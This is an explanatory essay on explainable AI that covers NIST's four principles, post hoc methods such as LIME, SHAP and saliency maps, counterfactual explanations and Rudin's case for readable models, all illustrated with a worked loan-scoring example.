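# Principles of explainable AI and how explainability differs from transparency and fairness

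## What is an AI system asked to explain, and how does it do so?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research and engineering that aims to give people reasons for what AI systems do. The reasons should be true of the system and understandable to the people who receive them. The field's examples come from credit scoring, medical diagnosis, image recognition and, more recently, chatbots.

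An AI system is built around a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a program that takes in data and does something with it, such as predicting a value, sorting items into classes or generating text. The system also includes whatever surrounds the model, such as a chat window or a content filter. Programmers once wrote the rules of such programs by hand, but most models today get theirs from training. An algorithm works through a large set of examples and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how inputs turn into outputs, to reduce the model's errors. A neural network, which passes data through many layers of connected units, can have billions of weights, and nobody chose any of them individually. A developer can therefore see every weight in a model and still not know why it produced a particular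 answer.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The output is the system's outcome or action, such as approving or denying a loan. The process is the procedures, design and workflow behind the system, including its documentation and the data that went into it. An applicant who asks why they were refused wants an explanation of an output, while someone who asks which past loans were used to train the system wants an explanation of the process. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) compared financial authorities and found no agreed definition of explainability. US agencies define it by how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD defines it by whether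 the people affected can understand how an outcome came about.

The explanation needed depends on who is asking. A person affected by a decision may want to contest it or do better next time. A user, such as a loan officer, has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation. Developers mostly want to find bugs. Auditors check the model independently of its developers, and regulators want to know whether it meets the rules. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than policyholders do.

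Demand for explanations grew with machine learning. DARPA, the US military's research agency, formulated an explainable-AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Gunning and Aha explained in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that the agency was responding to machine-learning applications that were very useful but could not explain their decisions to users. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) listed questions such a user would ask, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" Laws on automated decisions added to the demand, as did commercial caution, since banks are wary of models whose workings they do not know.

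### A model that anyone can read

An invented example will make the main kinds of explanation concrete. Suppose a lender scores loan applications with this formula:

score = 0.04 × income in thousands − 6 × debt ratio + 0.2 × years in job

The debt ratio is the share of income that goes to debt repayments. The lender approves any application that scores 1 or more. One applicant has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 0.4 and 2 years in the job. The score is 2.0 − 2.4 + 0.4 = 0.0, so the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant, with an income of 60, a debt ratio of 0.3 and 5 years in the job, scores 1.6 and gets the loan.

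The formula is already an explanation. Anyone who can multiply can see that an extra thousand of income adds 0.04 points and an extra tenth on the debt ratio subtracts 0.6, and can work out any score by hand. Phillips and colleagues call such a model self-interpretable, and list decision trees and regression models as common examples. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." But even a model with a simple form can be hard to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note in *Why Should I Trust You?* that if hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to a prediction, no user can reasonably make sense of it, even if they can see every weight.

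Even with three inputs, the formula alone only partly answers the refused applicant's question. The applicant probably wants to know which inputs made the difference, and that requires a comparison. The debt ratio took 2.4 points off this applicant's score, but it takes 1.8 points off the average applicant's. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Here, each attribution is the input's weight multiplied by the applicant's value minus the average applicant's value.

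| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 0.04 | 50 | 60 | −0.4 |
| Debt ratio | −6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Years in job | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | −0.6 |
| Score | | 0.0 | 1.6 | −1.6 |

The three attributions add up to −1.6, the gap between the two scores. They depend on the comparison, though, so a different set can also be correct for the same applicant. Comparing the applicant with a borderline case, who has an income of 60, a debt ratio of 0.3 and 2 years in the job and scores exactly 1, changes the attribution for years in the job from −0.6 to zero.

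A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. The refused applicant might be told, "With an income of 75, you would have been approved." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using a refused loan as an example. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a different result, and they argued that none of this requires explaining the model's internal logic.

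Ideally, a counterfactual describes the smallest change that would alter the decision, which Wachter and colleagues call the "closest possible world". Which change is smallest depends on how changes are measured. The applicant would also have qualified with a debt ratio of 0.23, with 7 years in the job, or with an income of 60 thousand and a debt ratio of 0.3 together. Arithmetic alone can't determine whether 25 thousand more in income is a bigger change than five more years in a job. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that several diverse counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what the person can change, may help more than the single nearest one.

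The definition also holds every other input constant, but in practice inputs often change together. If the applicant's repayments stay the same while income rises, the debt ratio falls, and an income of about 63 is enough. If the raise comes with a new job, years in the job reset to zero and the required income is about 69. The statement about 75 is still true of the formula, but it describes an applicant whose debts grow in proportion to their pay.

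### Models that nobody can read

The formula is a global explanation because it covers every applicant. The attributions and the counterfactual are local because they concern one decision. All of them were easy to get because the formula was readable. If the lender replaces it with a large neural network, someone has to construct the explanation after training, by analysing the network or by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs. Researchers call this a post hoc explanation. Whether a lender needs the unreadable model at all is disputed. Phillips and colleagues record the view that self-interpretable models sacrifice accuracy, and also the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's reply that in many cases they do not.

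Counterfactuals carry over to AI most directly. Software can try altered versions of an application until it finds a similar one that the network approves, without anyone examining the network's internals.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, also works from outside. To explain one refusal, the software generates many variations on the application, runs each through the network and records the results. It gives more importance to the variations that lie close to the real application. Then it fits a simple model, usually a linear one much like the loan formula, to those results, and the weights of the simple model are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

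L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, π measures closeness to the case in question, L is how badly g imitates f among the close cases, and Ω is how complicated g is, for example how many inputs it uses. For text, the variations leave out words. For images, they grey out patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed how this is useful with a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they saw the same images with LIME explanations, 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The group was small, and the students answered the same questions twice, so a second look may account for part of the change, although the snow was clearly visible the first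 time.

LIME has two built-in weaknesses, both of which its inventors acknowledge. A model's behaviour may be too irregular for a linear approximation to fit, even near the case being explained. The explanation is also limited to the features chosen at the start. If those features are patches of an image, for example, LIME cannot show that a model classes photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint.

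SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, extends the attributions in the table. It borrows Shapley values from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Here the inputs are the players and the output is the payoff. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, brings in the applicant's actual values one at a time, and notes how far each one moves the prediction. It then averages over every possible order. For M inputs, the attribution of input i is

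φ(i) = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where S runs over all the sets of other inputs and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the values in S are known. For a linear model with independent inputs this reduces to weight × (value − average), so SHAP applied to the loan formula gives −0.4, −0.6 and −0.6 again.

The averaging starts to matter when inputs interact. Say the lender takes off one further point whenever a debt ratio above 0.35 coincides with fewer than 3 years in the job. The refused applicant now scores −1.0. Start from the average applicant and change the debt ratio first, and it costs 0.6; the short time in the job then costs 1.6, because it triggers the penalty. Reverse the order and the costs swap. SHAP splits the difference and gives each input −1.1, which together with −0.4 for income accounts for the whole gap of −2.6. (A full calculation would average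 over the whole population of applicants, not start from a single typical one.)

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The attributions must sum to the model's actual output, a missing input must have an attribution of zero, and an input's attribution must not fall when its effect grows. The number of input sets to consider doubles with each added input and passes a billion at 30 inputs, so in practice software estimates the values from samples or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

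Saliency maps do a related job for images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from a linear model, in which the size of each pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. An image network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given picture. The weights of that function are the derivatives of a score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to each pixel. Each derivative measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in that pixel. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives, and their sizes can be displayed as a picture in which the influential pixels stand out.

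A derivative measures sensitivity, not contribution. In the loan formula, the derivatives are 0.04, −6 and 0.2 for every applicant. An applicant whose debt ratio is exactly average would get a SHAP attribution of zero for it, but the derivative would still be −6. The SHAP attribution measures how much the debt ratio moved this applicant's result away from the average, while the derivative measures how the result would change if the ratio changed. A reader who sees only a bar chart labelled "importance" cannot tell which of the two it shows.

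LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are local in their basic form. To get a global picture, Ribeiro and colleagues use software to choose a small, varied set of individual explanations that together cover the most important inputs. Other methods describe the whole model directly. For instance, a partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input changes. Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* covers several other global methods.

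### Models that write

A language model learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. Unlike a scoring formula, it can also produce explanations in ordinary sentences. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that let a person hold a two-way conversation about an explanation. Today anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and dispute its reply.

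Many language models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) elicited these steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, and found that they improved performance on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Developers have since trained models to produce such steps by default. Bengio and colleagues compare answers with and without a chain of thought, using a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and justified the answer line by line. A model with one considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, explained why the pencil and the candle fitted less well, and answered "coffee bean".

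The second response looks like a record of someone thinking. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) warns against taking the word "reasoning" to mean this, because in technical use it means only that the model produces intermediate text before the solution. LIME and SHAP calculate an explanation from a model's behaviour, by a procedure that someone else can check and repeat, whereas a chain of thought is further output from the same network that produced the answer and can need explaining as much as the answer does.

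## What should a good explanation satisfy?

Any of the explanations described so far can be unclear or inaccurate. A lender could send a refused applicant a table of attributions they can't understand, or a clear sentence that misdescribes the model. NIST's four principles set out what a good explanation should satisfy. NIST is a measurement institute, and Phillips and colleagues hoped the principles would give researchers a structure for measuring explanations. They published a public draft in August 2020 and the final version in September 2021. The principles apply only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable.

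The first principle, explanation, requires only that an explanation exists. The other three (meaningfulness, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits) concern its quality.

### The four principles

A system satisfies the explanation principle if it "delivers or contains accompanying evidence or reason(s) for outputs and/or processes." Phillips and colleagues deliberately set no standard of quality for the explanation, so it may be wrong, uninformative or unintelligible. The loan formula passes because anyone who has it can see how it works. A letter that gave a false reason for the refusal, such as the weather, would also pass. The lender would fail if, for example, it replaced the formula with a neural network, sent applicants only the word "refused" and kept no evidence about the decision or the process behind it.

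An explanation is meaningful if its intended audience understands it. It doesn't have to be true or make sense to everyone. What people find understandable depends on what they already know, and it changes as they gain experience with a system. When NIST announced the draft, Phillips illustrated this with two Star Trek characters. A doctor may need only Spock's technical account of why a machine recommends a treatment, while the patient may want Kirk's account of what it means for his life. The attribution table in the worked example would probably suit a loan officer, but many applicants would get more from hearing that an income of 75 thousand would have been enough. The table would not be meaningful to an applicant who couldn't understand it, even though every number in it is correct.

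The principle of explanation accuracy adds that an explanation must correctly reflect the reason for the output, the system's process, or both. A letter telling the applicant that their credit history was too short would be easy to understand but false, because the formula does not use credit history. The principle does not require full detail, since some audiences need only the critical points.

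A system meets the knowledge limits principle if it operates only under the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. Phillips and colleagues use the example of software that identifies bird species. Given a picture of an apple, it should report that it can't find a bird. Given a blurry picture of a bird, it should report that there is a bird but that the image is too poor to identify the species. The principle does not require every answer the system gives to be right.

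The loan formula meets neither requirement. Suppose the lender designed it for people in work, and a retired person applies with an income of 45, a debt ratio of 0.2 and no years in a job. The formula still produces a score of 0.6, and the lender refuses the loan. The formula also has no measure of confidence, so an applicant who scores 0.99 gets the same refusal as one who scores −3. To comply, the lender would have to add checks that send retired applicants and borderline cases to a loan officer.

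### Right decisions, wrong reasons

Explanation accuracy is easy to confuse with decision accuracy, which is whether the system's output is right. The original applicant, who scored 0.0, was refused a loan. That refusal was right if they would have defaulted and wrong if they would have repaid. In either case, the lender could send a true letter, which cites the applicant's income, debt ratio and time in the job, or a false one, which cites a short credit history.

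| | True letter | False letter |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant would have defaulted | Right decision, and the applicant learns what to work on | Right decision, but the applicant spends years building a credit history that the formula ignores |
| Applicant would have repaid | Wrong decision, but the letter shows what to contest | Wrong decision, and the letter hides what went wrong |

A true explanation of a wrong decision often looks like a bad explanation. A rejection letter might cite the applicant's two years in the job, even though they spent the previous twenty doing the same work for a rival firm. The reason is a poor one, but the fault lies in the formula, and the letter is useful because it exposes that fault. Similarly, explanations of the wolf-and-husky classifier pointed to snow because the classifier relied on snow. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence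 to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, warn that nobody can tell just by looking at an explanation that seems unreasonable whether the model reasons badly or the explanation method is faulty.

A false explanation of a correct decision is hard to catch because people have little reason to investigate a decision that was right. If the decision is also wrong, a plausible but false explanation letter leads the applicant to dispute an input that doesn't exist.

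Users may also react differently to the accuracy of a system and the accuracy of its explanations. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, pointed NIST to a 2019 experiment that measured how much 327 people trusted systems for detecting offensive tweets. Trust generally rose with the system's accuracy, but the accuracy of the explanations had a more complicated effect.

### Purpose and style

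How long or technical an explanation should be depends on why someone wants it. Phillips and colleagues describe an explanation's style of delivery by its level of detail, degree of interaction and format.

An explanation's detail can range from sparse to extensive, and its interaction can be declarative, one-way or two-way. A loan refusal letter is declarative because the applicant can't ask anything further. A web page where applicants could enter different incomes and see the resulting scores would be one-way, because they could query the system. In a two-way interaction, the system can also ask questions, such as whether the applicant expects to change jobs. The format may be a graph, written or spoken words, or an alert such as a siren, which can reach people who aren't paying attention.

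How much detail an explanation needs depends on who will use it and for what. The US National Weather Service has an alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", in which the first two words are the explanation. It leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, so it would score badly on some measures of accuracy. Phillips and colleagues still consider it appropriate, because many people have to understand it and act fast. They add that a little more information might help with people who have stopped responding after too many false alarms. An engineer debugging a system may instead want a long, technical account of its internal steps, with time to study it.

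A loan refusal falls somewhere between the two. The applicant doesn't need to react immediately and may spend months acting on the reasons, so the explanation should be longer than two words.

### Being clear and being accurate

Meaningfulness and accuracy conflict whenever a complete explanation would be long. Google (2020), commenting on NIST's draft, gave the language model GPT-3 as an extreme case. It has 175 billion weights, and people could not understand a full account of how they interacted to produce an output, nor would it be feasible to compute one every time. Simplifications and analogies would be readable but might not satisfy a literal reading of the principles. *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments* (Hadjimichael, 2020), written for a research organisation, also warns that an explanation everyone can understand may be of little use to anyone.

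Even with three inputs, a simplification can do harm. Suppose a lender tells an applicant, "We refused you because your debts were too high." The applicant pays off debts until their ratio falls from 0.4 to the average of 0.3, and reapplies. The new score is 0.6, and the lender refuses them again. A slightly longer sentence, saying that their income, debts and short time in the job all lowered the score, would have been nearly as easy to read and much less misleading.

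Phillips and colleagues deal with the problem by allowing flexibility in how people measure accuracy. They compare it to a neuroscience professor who explains a finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and friends. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell a lender which simplifications are acceptable. Nauta and colleagues make a more useful distinction between correctness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"). "Your debts lowered your score" is correct but incomplete, while "Your debts were the reason" is incorrect because the applicant would still have been refused the loan with average debts.

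On this view, much of the conflict is between making an explanation understandable and making it complete, and a short explanation can still be true. Correctness is at risk when someone explains by analogy or approximation, as LIME does when it fits a linear model to a nonlinear network.

### From the draft to the final text

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) published the draft of *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* on 18 August. More than 50 companies, industry groups and individuals sent comments, which appear in NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The draft wording of all four principles, available in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*, differs from the final wording.

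| Principle | Draft, August 2020 | Final, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Reasons for "all outputs" | Reasons for "outputs and/or processes" |
| Meaningfulness | Understandable to "individual users" | Understandable to "the intended consumer(s)" |
| Explanation accuracy | Reflects the process that generated the output | Reflects the reason for the output, the process, or both |
| Knowledge limits | Designed conditions *or* sufficient confidence | Designed conditions *and* sufficient confidence |

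ITI (2020), a trade association of technology companies, objected to the phrase "all outputs", arguing that a mortgage decision needs an explanation but an app that turns profile pictures into Renaissance portraits does not. Google made the same point about film recommendations. It also argued that a general description of a system can be more useful than reasons for each output, and that outside analysts can sometimes explain a harmful output afterward. In the final version, Phillips and colleagues dropped "all", added processes alongside outputs, and acknowledged that some systems may not need explanations.

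This loosened the first principle considerably. The draft required a lender to give a reason for every refusal, but under the final text a lender could satisfy the explanation principle by documenting how it built the formula, without explaining any refusal. However, the final definition of a process includes information about the data behind a system. Kwan, of San José State University, had complained that the draft principles covered outputs but not inputs.

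Changing "or" to "and" made the knowledge limits principle stricter. Suppose an applicant types an income of 50,000 into a form that expects thousands, so the system reads it as fifty million and gives a score of 1,998. If the lender measured confidence by distance from the cut-off, the system's confidence would be extremely high. That would have been enough to approve the loan under the draft, but under the final version the system must not answer, because nobody designed it for an income of fifty million.

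Hadjimichael asked whether "individual users" meant every user or perhaps just the engineers, and suggested "intended users", which is close to what NIST adopted. He also asked how the principles applied to systems that plan and act. The draft defined an output as the result of a query, while the final definition covers actions and gives automated driving as an example.

The draft had also sorted explanations into five types, which the law firm Wiley summarised in *Can AI Explain Itself?*: user benefit, societal acceptance, regulation and compliance, system development, and owner benefit. Microsoft (2020) suggested starting instead from who needs to understand the system and why. The final text replaces the five types with purpose and style, although its abstract still mentions "five categories of explanation". The final text also still lacks a "not" that Hadjimichael noticed was missing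 from the draft. Without it, the text says that Wachter and colleagues think explanations need to reflect the system's process, when they had argued the opposite.

Some critics wanted deeper changes. Rudin (2020) objected that the draft assumed people would start with an unreadable model and then explain it, when they should start with a readable one. Phillips and colleagues corrected their summary of her position, largely in her own words, but post hoc methods still take up much of the final report. Hoffman (2020) called each of the four principles "a myth" in an email of a few lines titled *NIST Draft on Explainability*.

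ITI wanted NIST to call its principles "attributes", because policymakers might take "principles" as settled. It also warned against using them to test or certify products, and asked how anyone would measure meaningfulness, to whom an explanation should be meaningful, and what to do when people disagree. NIST kept the word "principles", but the warning about certification was reasonable. Phillips himself had said when the draft came out that nobody yet knew the right benchmarks.

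### Other lists of principles

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute issued guidance in May 2020. SCL's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) notes that the guidance is not a statutory code. ICO's *The principles to follow* lists four: be transparent, be accountable, consider context, and reflect on the system's impact on individuals and society.

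The ICO's four principles are duties of an organisation, whereas NIST's describe a system. The ICO's transparency principle covers NIST's second and third principles in one phrase, "a truthful and meaningful explanation". Most of the rest concerns how people behave around the model. A lender following the guidance would tell applicants in advance that AI will help decide, put someone in charge of explanations, give applicants a person to contact to contest a decision, and consider whether the model could harm applicants. A lender could neglect all of this even if its formula were perfectly readable. None of the ICO's principles is about knowledge limits, although the ICO does ask, under impact, whether a system copes with unexpected changes.

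Leslie, who co-wrote the guidance, complained to NIST that the draft didn't mention it, and the final version does. The ICO has since put the guidance under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, according to the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*.

Nauta and colleagues considered only the quality of the explanation itself and divided it more finely, into twelve properties drawn from earlier literature. They called these the Co-12 because each name begins with "co". The examples in this table apply them to the loan refusal.

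| Property | What it means | In the refusal letter |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | True of the model | No mention of credit history |
| Completeness | Covers much of the model's behaviour | All three inputs appear |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Two identical applicants get the same reasons |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Incomes of 50 and 51 get similar reasons |
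| Contrastivity | Shows why this outcome and not another | States what would have led to approval |
| Covariate complexity | Uses concepts that people understand | "Debt ratio", not "feature 2" |
| Compactness | Short | One paragraph |
| Composition | Well organised and presented | The largest effects come first |
| Confidence | Indicates how certain the output or explanation is | Mentions that the score was a close call |
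| Context | Fits the user's needs | Concentrates on what the applicant can change |
| Coherence | Agrees with what people already believe | High debt counts against the applicant |
| Controllability | The user can influence the explanation | The applicant can ask about other incomes |

The most useful distinction here is between correctness and coherence. The false letter about credit history is coherent because most people expect a lender to consider credit history, so it would fool them. This is a practical danger because researchers often judge explanations by whether they look right. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explanation methods. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that seemed convincing, and only a fifth tested explanations on users.

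NIST has no separate principle for consistency or continuity, yet a lender would struggle to defend giving different reasons to two identical applicants, which can easily happen with methods that rely on random samples. The lists also differ in how much they emphasise contrast. Contrastivity favours answers to "why not?", while Phillips and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can find it easier to understand why a system did something than why it didn't. Contrast seems the better choice for a refused applicant, who mostly wants to know why they weren't approved.

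Some of the twelve properties compete with each other, such as completeness and compactness, and researchers don't have to use them all. *EXCODER* (2026), which concerns explanations for models that classify time series, covers five: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence.

### Do knowledge limits belong on the list?

Hadjimichael argued that the fourth principle is "not truly a property of an explanation" but a requirement that the system govern its own use. He also doubted that it was workable or useful. A model trained only to tell bird species apart has no "not a bird" category, so it will classify any picture as a bird. If the model instead gives every species a low probability, users can already see that its answer is unreliable, so the principle adds nothing.

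The first part of this argument is right about the wording. A system could respect its knowledge limits by stopping whenever it reached them, without explaining anything. Another system could explain every output truthfully and clearly without ever declining to answer. If each can happen without the other, the duty to stop is a matter of system design. The loan example supports this, since the lender has to build the checks around the formula, and rewriting the letters would not help.

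But there is usually something to explain when a system has to stop. When the bird software reports that it can't find a bird in the picture of an apple, Phillips and colleagues count the report as both an answer and an explanation. Nauta and colleagues partly cover this under confidence, which they treat as information an explanation can contain. The doubt about whether the principle is workable is weaker. A bird classifier may have no concept of an apple, but its developers can add a separate check for pictures without birds. Probabilities also help little if the user never sees them or doesn't know how low is too low. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Comments to NIST on Explainable AI Principles* (2021) defended the principle as a way to make AI systems safer.

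A better reason to keep the fourth principle on a list about explanations is that an explanation can satisfy the first three and still be useless. The retired applicant scored 0.6, and two years in a job would have added the missing 0.4. The lender could therefore write, "With two years in your current job, you would have been approved." That sentence is clear and true of the formula, but it doesn't help someone who has retired.

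## Must an explanation describe what the system really did?

NIST's third principle requires an explanation to be true of the system. The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) is more permissive. It defines an explanation as a rationale or a justification expressed in a way that people can understand. A rationale names one or more causes that affected the system when it made a decision. A justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it played any part in the decision.

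Suppose the refused applicant from the worked example also missed three payments on a car loan last year. Many loan officers would refuse a loan for that alone, so the missed payments justify the refusal. But they didn't cause it, because the formula uses only income, debt ratio and years in the job. Someone with the same three numbers and no missed payments would also have scored 0.0.

A justification can be true even if it isn't what caused the decision. "Three missed payments are sufficient grounds for refusing a loan" may be true, but "We refused you because you missed three payments" is false if the missed payments didn't cause the refusal. Most people who read the first statement in a refusal letter would take it to mean the second. They might then catch up on the car loan, reapply and score 0.0 again.

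A justification can even predict the system's decisions. ISO/IEC use "behavioural accuracy" to mean how closely a system's actual decisions match what an explanation leads people to expect. If everyone the formula refused happened to have missed payments, and nobody it approved had, the rule "we refuse people who miss payments" would have perfect behavioural accuracy. It would still misdescribe how the formula reached every decision.

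ISO/IEC also accept that an explanation for end users may put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings, for example by focusing on the inputs a person can change. This is sensible if the lender is choosing among real causes, since an applicant who can't earn more may still be able to pay off debts. But ISO/IEC's reasons for wanting explainability include finding the causes of an incorrect decision and checking that a decision was made for the right reasons. Only a rationale helps with those. A lender investigating a mistaken refusal would learn nothing about its formula from the car loan.

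### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post hoc explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model perfectly, a lender could discard the model and use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the people who receive it don't know which cases those are.

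She mainly criticizes building a second, simpler model to imitate the first. The imitation can make the same predictions from different inputs. For example, young people have usually spent less time in their jobs, so the rule "refuse applicants under 30" might reproduce most of the loan formula's refusals, even though the formula doesn't use age.

Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that race correlates with both age and criminal history in the data. A linear model could therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS never used it. She would rather call such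 models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations.

An explanation can also leave out so much that it stops being informative. Rudin shows two nearly identical saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the picture the network uses, but not why that part suggests a husky more than a flute.

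Rudin's other complaints are practical. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know they have to. If they could read the model, they would see the omission. Similarly, a loan officer who can read the loan formula knows that it ignores guarantors, and can take a guarantor into account without counting them twice.

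Complicated models also give people more opportunities to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. With the loan formula's three inputs, the chance is about 3%.

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "With an income of 75, you would have been approved," can be exactly true of a neural network, and the lender can check it by running the network once. The lender can also check whether an imitation model agrees with the network about a particular applicant, and discard the explanation if it doesn't. It is much harder to find out whether the two agree for the same reasons, and here Rudin's argument holds. If an imitation relies on inputs that the original ignores, it can at most provide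 a justification for the decision.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models for some high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. She expects commercial resistance, because a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could do the calculation themselves.

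### Does a readable model predict less well?

Rudin's rule would have little effect if opaque models were usually more accurate, as many people believe they are. When DARPA announced its explainable-AI programme, it included a chart in which the more accurate kinds of model were less explainable. Rudin points out that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes.

She offers several counterexamples. One is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS learned the model from data on Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

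This comparison shows that secrecy didn't make COMPAS more accurate, but it doesn't test whether complexity would. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself thinks people could read it if its owner published it. She has better evidence from other recidivism studies, in which standard machine-learning methods were about as accurate as readable ones.

A 2018 competition to predict loan defaults, run by the credit-scoring company FICO, was a more direct test. FICO told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the two approaches.

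Readable models can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data and then fixing them.

Rudin explains why accurate, readable models might be common using what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models whose accuracy is close to the best available. A limited amount of data often isn't enough to distinguish between many quite different models. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the observation that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

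Finding the simple model can take a lot of computation. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the amount of accuracy the user would give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose a lender can choose between 3 rules that misclassify 34% of past borrowers and 20 rules that misclassify 30%. With λ at 0.01, the short list costs 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the long one costs 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, so the short list wins. With λ at 0.002, the costs are 0.346 and 0.340, and the long list wins. A trade-off between accuracy and simplicity can therefore exist within this method. Rudin's claim is that it is often small or absent when people compare the best readable model with the best opaque one.

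Much of her evidence comes from her own projects, and all of it dates from 2019 or earlier, so it can't show how readable models compare with the tabular methods of 2025 and 2026. Models may also tie on recidivism partly because it is hard for any model to predict whether someone will be arrested.

The evidence also comes mostly from tables whose columns mean something, such as income or age. Deep networks have a large advantage on images. Rudin's colleagues tried to make such a network easier to understand by having it compare parts of a new photograph with parts of its training images, such as the head of a typical blue jay. The network uses the weighted similarities to name the species, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A person can see which parts the network matched, but may find it hard to understand the measure of similarity it learned.

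A lender works with a table of incomes and debts, so it should at least try a readable model first. But nobody has a short list of rules that could replace a system that writes essays.

### Explaining a decision without opening the model

Wachter and colleagues defend counterfactual explanations, which do not describe the model's internal logic, by adapting a philosophical account of knowledge. On that account, you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues propose that q explains someone's belief in p if they would stop believing p were q false. In their example, a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn, and the star sign explains the trust even though it is no evidence of trustworthiness. Similarly, a low income explains a loan refusal if a higher income would have reversed it, even if income is a poor predictor of who repays.

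They tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. Even this network had 941 weights, and a list of them would not have helped any student. A counterfactual was much shorter. For one student with an exam score of 39 and a predicted grade slightly above average, it was this: a score of 34 would have made the prediction exactly average.

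To find a counterfactual, the software searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises large changes. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in CORELS.)

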